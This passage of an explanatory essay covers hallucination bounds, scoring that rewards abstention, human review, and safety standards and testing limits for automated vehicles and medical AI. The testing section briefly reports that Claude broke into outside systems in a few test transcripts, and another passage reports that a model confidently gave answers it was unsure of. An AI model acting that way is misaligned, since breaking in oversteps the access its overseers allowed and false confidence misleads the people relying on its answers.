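Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training data appear only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of the birthday statements in new text will then be ones that the model has never seen. A calibrated model has to give about 20% of its probability to unseen statements, but it can't tell which of them are true. For each person, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements. In general,

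rate of made-up facts ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − correction terms

The correction terms can be large. In Kalai and Vempala's simplest version, one of them is 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones. For birthdays that is 300/364, or 82%, which is more than enough to cancel a bound of 20%. Kalai and colleagues later proved a tighter version that also covers answers to questions. With 100 million training examples, its correction terms add up to about 2 percentage points, so the model would make up at least 18% of its birthday statements, less any miscalibration.

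*Innovation* (2026) separates the claim that a calibrated model must make up some facts from the claim about how many it must make up. It notes that the original bound also assumes that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others. Without that assumption, the bound weakens as the training set grows and eventually gives no information.

The theorem also does not apply to many falsehoods. Arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn, so errors in it are not statistically necessary. Titles of books and articles usually appear in many places, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical need for a model to invent references either. A publication date, in contrast, is arbitrary because no rule determines it. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of *The Shining*, which came out in 1977.

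In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) studied experimentally how made-up facts depend on calibration and the share of facts seen once. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* reports that invention rose and fell with the novelty of the training data, which supports the theory's main prediction. Miao and Kearns also deliberately miscalibrated models so that the models favoured facts they had learned well, which reduced the number of made-up facts.

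### Whether the bound is a floor

Finished products can have error rates below the bound, because developers don't have to keep a model calibrated in this sense. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never makes up a fact, but it is badly miscalibrated because real text contains far more than those answers. Kalai and Vempala likewise warn that their theorem doesn't prove made-up facts are inevitable, and note that training after pretraining makes models invent fewer facts but also makes them less calibrated.

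Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing that remains to how developers score models. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns none, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but could still score such an admission below a fair answer with made-up facts.

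They propose telling the model how confident it must be to answer, and penalising wrong answers accordingly. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p then expects p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a confidence of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives 2 for 75%, which doesn't match its own formula.) This is the same threshold as for the spam filter, where a wrong answer corresponds to a lost email and a withheld right answer to missed spam.

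Xu and colleagues (2024) used the theory of computation to give a different argument for inevitability. They proved that, for some possible set of right answers, any language model will be wrong on infinitely many inputs. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, reply that infinitely many inputs can still have a tiny total probability. If the number i comes up with probability (1/2)^i, for example, infinitely many numbers are above 20, but together they come up less than once in a million draws. They prove that enough correct training data can make the probability of a false answer as small as one likes.

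The proof uses a program that memorises the answer to every short question in its training data, so the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10^28 possible strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues accept that the amount of data can be huge, and say this reflects how little their proof assumes about language.

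They treat Kalai and Vempala's result as outside their scope, and it is compatible with theirs. A training set that covers nearly every question many times contains few facts seen only once, so the lower bound would be close to zero. But real data may never reach that coverage. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections, the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows. A model has to look up such facts or decline to answer.

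### Error and abstention in 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that rewards declining to answer in roughly the way Kalai and colleagues recommend. The benchmark consists of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and its score subtracts wrong answers from right ones without penalising refusals. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero.

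Scores are now much higher, although Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions in October 2026. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46. The benchmark reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. A low rate alone doesn't make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would score 0%.

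These figures imply roughly how often two of the models answered, and how they would compare if a wrong answer cost more or less than a right one gains:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score with no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 59 | 54 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 68 | 46 | −130 |

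Fable 5.1 is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, which might be true when someone is collecting ideas to check later. Carbon is far better for a pharmacist checking doses. This comparison assumes that each model would answer the same questions whatever the penalty for a wrong answer, but a model told the penalty might decline more often.

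Some changes between versions only move a model along this trade-off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did. The newer model gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is about the same, so counting only the right answers or only the wrong ones would give a misleading picture of the change.

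### Whose costs count

The thresholds assume that one decision-maker bears all the costs. But the company that sets a threshold often pays for the people who handle difficult cases, while others suffer from the errors. Suppose handing over a case costs the company one unit, and each error costs the company 5 units and the people affected another 20. The company's own threshold is 1/5, or 20%, but counting everyone's costs gives 1/25, or 4%. In the earlier table, the 20% threshold leads to 31 errors per 1,000 cases, and the 4% threshold leads to 6.

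Caution can also harm people outside the company that chooses it. Anthropic says its filters against misusing Fable 5.1 for hacking will continue to block some harmless requests, because the model's greater hacking skill called for a wider safety margin. This helps potential victims of attacks but blocks some honest programmers' work, and neither group set the threshold. The company may still have struck the right balance.

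Even a fair-minded developer has trouble putting the right numbers on the harm an error does. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match penalties to real harm, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They suggest stating a threshold openly, even if it is somewhat arbitrary. A stated threshold makes tests fairer, but it doesn't show whether the people affected would accept it. Adding up harms and savings also ignores who bears the harm, so enough small savings can outweigh a severe injury to one person.

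### The limits of human review

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to handing a case to a person, which is realistic only if the person then gets the case right. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer errs on 3% of cases when 100 arrive in a day, 8% when 200 arrive and 15% when 400 arrive, because tired people check less carefully. For the 1,000 cases in the earlier table, the combined errors of the model and the reviewer are as follows.

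| Hand over if the chance of error exceeds | Cases for the reviewer | Model's errors | Reviewer's errors | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never hand over | 0 | 71 | 0 | 71 |
| 20% | 100 | 31 | 3 | 34 |
| 10% | 200 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| 4% | 400 | 6 | 60 | 66 |

The most cautious threshold is now almost as bad as having no reviewer. A developer who measured only the model's errors would see them fall from 16 to 6 and think the system had improved.

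Reviewers can also trust a model too much. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 after submitting legal research with made-up cases they believed were real. One incident doesn't show how common the problem is, but the incentive to skip checking gets stronger as models improve. If 99% of answers are right, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it will also be right 99% of the time, and careful checking will rarely find an error.

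The wording of models' answers gives reviewers little help in finding the wrong ones. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no wording that signalled doubt, so a reviewer who checked only the answers that sounded doubtful would miss three quarters of the errors. Of the answers that sounded doubtful, 64% were wrong, compared with 40% of the others. When a question left out something necessary, such as which person or place it referred to, only 5.7% of the models' attempted answers stated an assumption or pointed out the gap. Anthropic still found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5, a newer model, confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

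### When handing over is unsafe

For some tasks, waiting for a person is dangerous. A car at 65 mph covers about 950 feet in the ten seconds that a remote worker might need to answer a question, and if it stops in its lane to wait, another car may hit it from behind. A taxi stopped at the kerb can ask the same question with almost no risk. The risk of asking for help therefore changes from moment to moment, and a developer who assigns it a single value will make the car ask too often on the freeway or too rarely at the kerb.

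Declining can also do harm in a conversation. Someone who asks a chatbot what to do after swallowing the wrong medicine loses time if the reply is only "I don't know". The number of a poison control centre would help even if the model had no information about the medicine. Developers can set d separately for each situation, but they have to measure how often the fallback causes harm, and the system uses the fallback in the cases that are hardest for it.

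## Better than a human, or below a fixed limit

A company that chooses its own error threshold weighs harm to other people against its own costs, so governments and standards bodies also set public standards. The same system can pass one of these standards and fail another, because they use different tests. Some compare a machine with the people it would replace, some set a maximum failure rate, and some require a documented judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

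### Fewer casualties than human drivers

The ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry (BMVI) set out the simplest comparison in *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). Regulators should license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving, which the commission called a positive balance of risk. If it does, unavoidable residual risks are no reason to keep the technology off the road. The Australian research centre iMOVE summarises the commission's view more strongly, saying that automated driving is then an ethical imperative.

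The commission named no margin, so a fleet with 1% fewer casualties than human drivers would pass. To test whether such a low bar makes sense, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the think tank RAND modelled US road deaths under different release policies in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They used 500 scenarios, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*. One policy allowed automated cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the others required them to be 75% or 90% safer.

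Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports on a model of when to release autonomous vehicles. Releasing them when they were slightly safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting, in nearly all conditions in the short term and in all conditions in the long term. In some scenarios, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. Slightly safer cars start saving lives at once, and the model also assumes that using them helps developers improve them.

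This result depends on how people react to crashes as well as on how many there are. Suppose human drivers cause 40,000 deaths a year and automated cars could do a quarter of all driving. Cars that are 10% safer would save 1,000 lives a year, and cars that are 90% safer would save 9,000. If reaching 90% takes ten years under either policy, early release saves at least 10,000 lives in those ten years. But if early crashes turn people against the technology and half as many ever adopt it, early release saves 4,500 fewer lives a year from the tenth year on, and its lead is gone a little over two years later.

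A margin of 10% would also be hard to verify. The adjustment for unreported crashes alone raises Waymo's human benchmark by almost half, and a much smaller error in the benchmark could make it impossible to tell a car that is 10% safer than human drivers from one that is no safer.

### Which human driver

The average crash rate for human drivers includes crashes by drunk, tired and distracted people. Suppose, with invented figures, that drunk drivers account for 5% of all miles and crash ten times as often per mile as sober ones. The average crash rate is then 1.45 times the sober rate. A self-driving car that crashes 20% less often than average still crashes 16% more often than a sober driver.

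Whether such a car makes the roads safer depends on whose trips it replaces. If it replaces trips of all kinds in proportion, crashes on those trips fall by 20%. If it replaces only sober people's trips, crashes on those trips rise by 16%. The number of crashes stays the same when drunk drivers would have driven just under 2% of the miles it replaces.

Britain has chosen a stricter benchmark than the average human driver. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for roads to be safer with them than without. The Department for Transport, which published draft principles for applying this standard in *Automated vehicles* (2026), notes that average drivers include people who have the skills to be competent but are not always careful.

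Choosing the benchmark took years. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, consulted on three candidates: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. When the government of the time later proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some critics wanted a higher standard, and others doubted that the vehicles could meet even this one.

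The draft describes careful and competent driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to the weather. Examiners can test this behaviour before a vehicle has driven enough miles to have a meaningful crash record. But the department assumes that vehicles that pass these tests will crash as rarely as careful human drivers do. A vehicle could pass every test and still have a rare fault that no examiner thought of.

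That assumption will be hard to check against crash data without mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers. The draft nevertheless says any human data used for comparison should sufficiently represent drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.

The department also considered a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out. Early fleets in Britain will be too small to give statistically significant results, some police forces have had problems recording collisions, and crash data arrive only after the decision to authorise a vehicle. These are good reasons not to rely on a crash target at authorisation, but weaker reasons to have none later, when the fleets are larger and the minister must report on their safety every year.

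The Dutch vehicle authority is considering an even more demanding benchmark for automated lane-keeping systems: an expert driver, skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

International rules use much the same words as the British Act but allow more ways of applying them. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted a regulation for driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It requires them to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). The regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of the countries party to the underlying treaty object within six months of a notice issued on 30 July (United Nations, 2026). Proposed guidance would let manufacturers explain how they apply the benchmark, without favouring any one method (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS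 guidance and interpretation document*). Two companies could therefore both claim to meet the benchmark while measuring different things.

Any human benchmark also changes over time. The British government wants to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured on the roads by 65% from 2022–2024 levels by 2035. If safer human driving produced the whole reduction and traffic stayed the same, a vehicle that only matched today's drivers would be nearly three times as dangerous as the drivers of 2035.

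### Limits that apply whatever people do

Aviation regulators use a fixed number. In the United States and Europe, they expect any failure condition that would be catastrophic for an airliner to have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. They derived this limit in three steps:

1. Accident records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours.
2. About a tenth of these accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems, or one per ten million hours.
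3. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them.

The figure of one in a billion is therefore a limit for each failure condition, not for the whole aircraft, and it was based on the safety record of earlier aircraft. It also depends on the number of failure conditions. If 1,000 conditions were all at the limit, catastrophic failures would happen once per million hours, ten times as often as intended. Engineers can list the ways a hydraulic system might fail, but nobody can list every scene that might confuse a driverless taxi. Even in aviation, regulators don't require a calculated failure probability for software. Instead, they require stricter development methods where a fault could do more harm.

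IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that keep machinery and plants safe, defines four safety integrity levels. For a system that works continuously, the level limits dangerous failures per hour, and for one that acts only occasionally, it limits the share of those occasions on which the system fails.

| Level | Average hours between dangerous failures | Failures when needed |
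| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100,000 to 1 million | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 million to 10 million | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 10 million to 100 million | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 100 million to 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

Engineers choose the level by working backwards from a tolerable accident rate. Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank would rise dangerously once in ten years, and the owner will tolerate a burst tank once in 20,000 years. The automatic shutdown may then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which requires level 3. The standard defines the levels, but someone else has to decide what accident rate is tolerable.

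For automated driving, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) suggested a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. That is one death per 300 million miles at an average of 30 mph, but one per 150 million at 15 mph, so an hourly limit allows a slow city taxi twice as many deaths per mile. The limit was only indicative and was based on accident data for human-driven vehicles. Manufacturers could use another measure if they showed that it left no unreasonable risk.

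The 2022 text defined unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The EU's number was thus a convenient form of the comparison with humans. (The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026, and the recitals on Europalov mention changes to several definitions to align them with the UN's work.)

A fixed limit can be stricter or looser than a comparison with human performance. Suppose the limit is one death per ten million hours. If human drivers cause three deaths in that time and a machine would cause two, the limit rules out a machine that would save lives. The same limit would allow a machine that causes 0.9 deaths where human drivers cause 0.5, even though more people would die. The advantage of a fixed limit is that it can be used when there is no human record to compare with, as with a new kind of chemical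 plant.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law considers costs as well as fixed limits. Employers must keep risks as low as reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal explained in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, published an upper and a lower bound for risk in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It normally regards an activity as unacceptable, whatever its benefits, if the yearly risk of death is above 1 in 1,000 for a worker or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. It considers a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable and doesn't usually demand further reductions. Between these bounds, the employer has to keep reducing the risk until the next precaution would cost grossly more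 than it is worth.

Suppose that each of a factory's 1,000 neighbours has a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000, and a new valve would halve this for 20 years. The valve would prevent 0.1 deaths on average. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £200,000. A valve that costs £500,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit (the law gives no exact figure), the factory must install the valve, because it costs less than £600,000.

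The rule treats reducible and irreducible error differently. If no model could remove an error, the only precautions left are to change the inputs, add safeguards or restrict the system's use. The error is then tolerable if the remaining risk is below the upper bound. A reducible error that poses the same risk can be unacceptable because someone could remove it cheaply.

### Judging the residual risk

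Medical device makers follow ISO 14971, which prescribes a procedure for managing risk but doesn't set an acceptable level. The manufacturer first sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then estimates the probability and severity of each harm the device could cause. It reduces the risks, preferably through safer design, then through protective measures, and lastly through warnings. If a residual risk fails the criteria and further reduction isn't practicable, the manufacturer can weigh it against the medical benefit. Finally, it judges all the residual risks together.

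This lets a risky device remain available if patients need it badly enough. A chemotherapy pump and a cosmetic laser could cause serious burns at the same rate, and a manufacturer could reasonably accept that rate only for the pump. The weakness is that the company that profits from the device sets the criteria, although regulators can challenge them.

ISO 21448, a standard for driving functions, covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken, as when the taxi detected a flood and kept going. The standard sorts driving situations by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers must make the known hazards safe enough and search for unknown ones until they can argue that few remain. In the long-tail view, the unknown hazards are the failure types that have not yet appeared in the log. Manufacturers must have a criterion for accepting the remaining risk,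 but the standard lets them choose it.

The EU's AI Act applies a similar procedure to AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education and medical devices. Under *Article 9*, the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must both be "judged to be acceptable". Providers must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible and test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. They must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

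The article doesn't define "acceptable". Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* that the Commission's original approach was unworkable, and that the law should consider what is reasonable and weigh costs against benefits. The final text softened the duty to reduce risks from "as far as possible" to what is "technically feasible", but it still leaves out cost, which the British rule includes. A provider could read the article as requiring every precaution that engineers can build, or only enough to make the remaining risk acceptable.

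None of these duties applies yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the EU moved the date for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did so mainly because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance weren't ready. The date for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, moved to 2 August 2028. Vehicles have their own EU rules, so Article 9 doesn't apply directly to driverless taxis.

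### An eye test and a breast screening trial

Two medical trials show how a threshold set in advance differs from a comparison with people. The IDx-DR system examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and gives a result without a doctor. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) compared the system's results with those of a specialist reading centre that had more detailed images. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics. The complete analysis covered 819 of them, of whom 198 had more than mild disease.

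| Measure | Threshold | Result | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity (share of diseased patients it detected) | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity (share of other patients it cleared) | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

IDx-DR passed both thresholds, and the US Food and Drug Administration authorised it in 2018. It had missed about 25 of the 198 people with the disease. The confidence interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so a system with a true sensitivity slightly below that threshold could have passed by chance. The system gave a usable result for 96% of patients, and the others would have needed another examination.

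The threshold may have been stricter than a comparison with doctors. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly detected between 33% and 73% of cases by a similar reference standard. A system that detected 80% of cases would have failed the trial even though it found a larger share than those doctors did. This comparison is rough because the studies had different patients. But for many people with diabetes, the most relevant alternative is no eye examination at all, so even a mediocre system could prevent blindness.

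The Swedish MASAI trial compared AI-supported breast screening with ordinary practice, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for them (Lund University describes the design). The trial therefore tested software and radiologists together against a benchmark of two specialists.

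The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups. Its main outcome was interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026).

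This trial tested non-inferiority, meaning whether the new method was worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, and AI-supported screening passed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the data are too uncertain to establish a reduction. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI-supported screening and 93 with standard screening, and a standard calculation gives a 95% interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial shows that the AI method is unlikely to be much worse, but it does not show that the method prevents interval cancers.

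Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary double reading. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. According to epocrates, the improvement in sensitivity was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density. ICT&amp;health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that earlier results from the same trial showed 44% less reading work for radiologists and 29% more cancers detected.

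The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation, though. These percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, or about 76 more, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have surfaced in a later screening round, when they might have been harder to treat. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient, and finding these raises sensitivity but exposes women to unnecessary treatment. Even so, equal safety with 44% less reading is a strong case for using the system where radiologists are scarce.

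### How much safer people want machines to be

Surveys suggest that people want far more than a positive balance of risk. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept different levels of traffic risk in a set of scenarios. Some judged self-driving vehicles and others judged human-driven ones. By comparing the risks that the same share of each group accepted, Liu and colleagues estimated that self-driving vehicles would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. The risk would have to be about a hundredth of the existing traffic risk for half the respondents to find it broadly acceptable.

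A factor of four to five means 75% to 80% fewer casualties, and a factor of 100 means 99% fewer. Waymo's taxis have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so by that measure they would meet the first demand but not the second.

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies, with 4,566 participants in total, on why people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. It identifies two biases. People trust an algorithm less than a person with the same record, and most people think they drive better than average. Someone who believes they crash half as often as the average driver, which is true of some careful drivers, will see a self-driving car that crashes 20% less often than average as 60% more dangerous than driving themselves.

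British research found less extreme views. Participants in six Department for Transport workshops moderately supported the careful and competent standard, and accepted it more readily once they understood that it was higher than the standard of an average driver. Many respondents to a survey by the consultancy DG Cities did not prioritise safety, but raising it above the careful and competent level could still have significantly increased support.

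Shariff and colleagues warn that these demands could delay a technology that saves lives, and RAND's model gives an idea of how many people could die as a result. If a government waited for cars a hundred times as safe as human drivers, it would accept thousands of deaths caused by those drivers to avoid a much smaller number caused by machines. Survey answers may change with experience, since it is easier to reject a hypothetical car than one that has driven a neighbour safely to work for a year.

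Other good reasons to demand a margin don't depend on bias. Pedestrians and cyclists bear part of the risk without having chosen to ride in the car. One software fault can recur across a whole fleet. A safety estimate may also be wrong, particularly if it comes from the manufacturer. A factor of four leaves room for a large error in the estimate, but a margin of 10% leaves almost none.

These reasons justify a margin but not a factor of 100. They also weaken as evidence accumulates, because a long and independently checked record reduces the chance that the estimate is wrong. Addressing the concern about pedestrians requires a separate check on their risk, which a higher overall standard doesn't provide.

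### One fleet, different verdicts

The standards differ most clearly on a system that is safer on average but worse for one group. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warned the government that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can hide important differences. In response, the British draft includes a principle that automated vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

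A hypothetical fleet of self-driving cars drives ten million hours a year in one city. It protects people in cars very well but has a fault that makes it overlook some cyclists at dusk. The table compares the serious injuries it causes with those human drivers would cause over the same hours.

| People injured | Human drivers | Fleet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In cars | 80 | 20 |
| Cyclists, because of the dusk fault | 0 | 10 |
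| Cyclists, for other reasons | 20 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 45 |

The fleet injures 55% fewer people overall than human drivers do, but 25% more cyclists. Suppose also that one serious injury in 50 is fatal. The fleet would then cause 0.9 deaths a year, compared with two for human drivers.

| Standard | Would the fleet pass? |
| --- | --- |
| Positive balance of risk | Yes, total harm is lower |
| RAND's 10% policy | Yes, deaths are 55% lower |
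| One death per ten million hours | Yes, but only just |
| British draft principles | Probably not, because cyclists face more risk |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Only if repairing the fault would cost grossly more than it is worth |
| Separate judgement of each hazard | Probably not while the dusk fault remains |

The German commission's report leaves some doubt about its verdict, because another of its rules forbids people who create traffic risks from sacrificing those who are not involved. But that rule concerns how a car should act when an accident is unavoidable, and failing to notice a cyclist does not involve choosing between victims.

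One compromise is to keep the fleet off the roads at dusk until developers repair the fault. Suppose a fifth of the driving and a fifth of all the other injuries happen then. At dusk the fleet injures 4 people in cars and 13 cyclists a year, while human drivers would injure 16 and 4. The restriction would therefore spare 9 cyclists and injure 12 more people in cars. Someone who counts only total injuries should oppose it, because it leaves three more people injured overall, but someone who thinks cyclists shouldn't be put in danger to make people in cars safer should support it.

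Repairing the fault would end the disagreement, because the fleet would then injure 35 people, including 15 cyclists, which is fewer than human drivers would injure in both groups. Until then, the standards differ on whether the fleet may keep driving at dusk, and the answer depends on how long the repair takes and whether it works.

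## How much testing shows that an error rate is low

The number of deaths the hypothetical fleet would cause was known from the start. A real regulator sees only how often a system fails in tests or in use. A system can therefore meet a limit long before anyone can show that it does, and for the strictest limits, showing it would take centuries of testing.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to exp(−p·n) when p is small. Testers can rule out a value of p with 95% confidence if such a clean run would happen at most 5% of the time at that value. Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, this requires p·n to be at least 3, so

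95% upper bound after n trials without a failure ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 clean trials, testers can say that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. The table applies the rule to three limits.

| Limit | Clean testing needed | How long it takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tank shutdown fails at most once in 2,000 uses | 6,000 uses | 100 hours, at one test a minute |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years, with 100 cars |
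| One failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 342 years, with 1,000 machines |

The second row comes from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which uses the US road death rate for 2013 and assumes that the cars drive day and night at 25 mph. Cars twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test, because they have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. Cars ten times as safe have a 74% chance. If one death occurs, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the cars need 435 million miles instead of 275 million.

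Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate like that of human drivers to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. This would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years with the same 100 cars.

The rule also holds only if testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. Anthropic (2026) searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems, and found three incidents. The company later found a fourth in a set of transcripts it had overlooked.

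### Failure rates too low to test

Two groups of researchers argued in 1993 that testing alone can't establish the failure rates that aviation requires. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

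Butler and Finelli then asked whether testers could extrapolate from how reliability improves as engineers remove bugs. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs. But at ten inputs a second, the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear. The same calculation for five other programs gave 45,000 to 680,000 years.

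Combining several programs doesn't reduce the testing needed, because their programmers may have made similar mistakes. If two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours, provided their failures are independent. Testing the pair for shared failures takes as long as testing a single program to the same limit.

Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that testing, reliability growth models, backup systems and good engineering practice, even combined, often fell short of the required confidence by several orders of magnitude. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they considered this conclusion still valid and noted that some requirements had become stricter. For example, the protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was to fail at most once in a billion uses, compared with once in ten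 million for an earlier reactor.

They did not propose a universal limit on what testing can show, because that depends on the system and the available evidence. Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. The tank shutdown is an easy case because its limit is modest and each test is short.

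### Every update is a new system

Waymo's taxis had driven 271 million miles by June 2026, close to the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but they used many versions of the software. Strigini, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defends that calculation and points out that it assumes that neither the system nor the way it is used changes. Strictly, each update creates a new system with no driving record. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test results as evidence only for the version tested, and concludes that every version needs some road testing.

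If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and receives an update every month, each version covers about 17 million miles. Even if no one dies in those miles, they show only that the version's death rate is below about 17 per 100 million miles, 16 times the human rate. Repeatedly correcting a system therefore weakens the evidence about it, even when the corrections improve it. But discarding all the earlier miles seems too strict, because most updates change only part of the software.

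### Adding what is already known

Bayesian methods combine test results with earlier evidence, such as a proof that a simple backup system will stop the car. But they normally require a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a conservative version that needs much less information. An assessor might state only 90% confidence that a car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. The method considers every set of probabilities that fits this statement and uses the one least favourable to the car.

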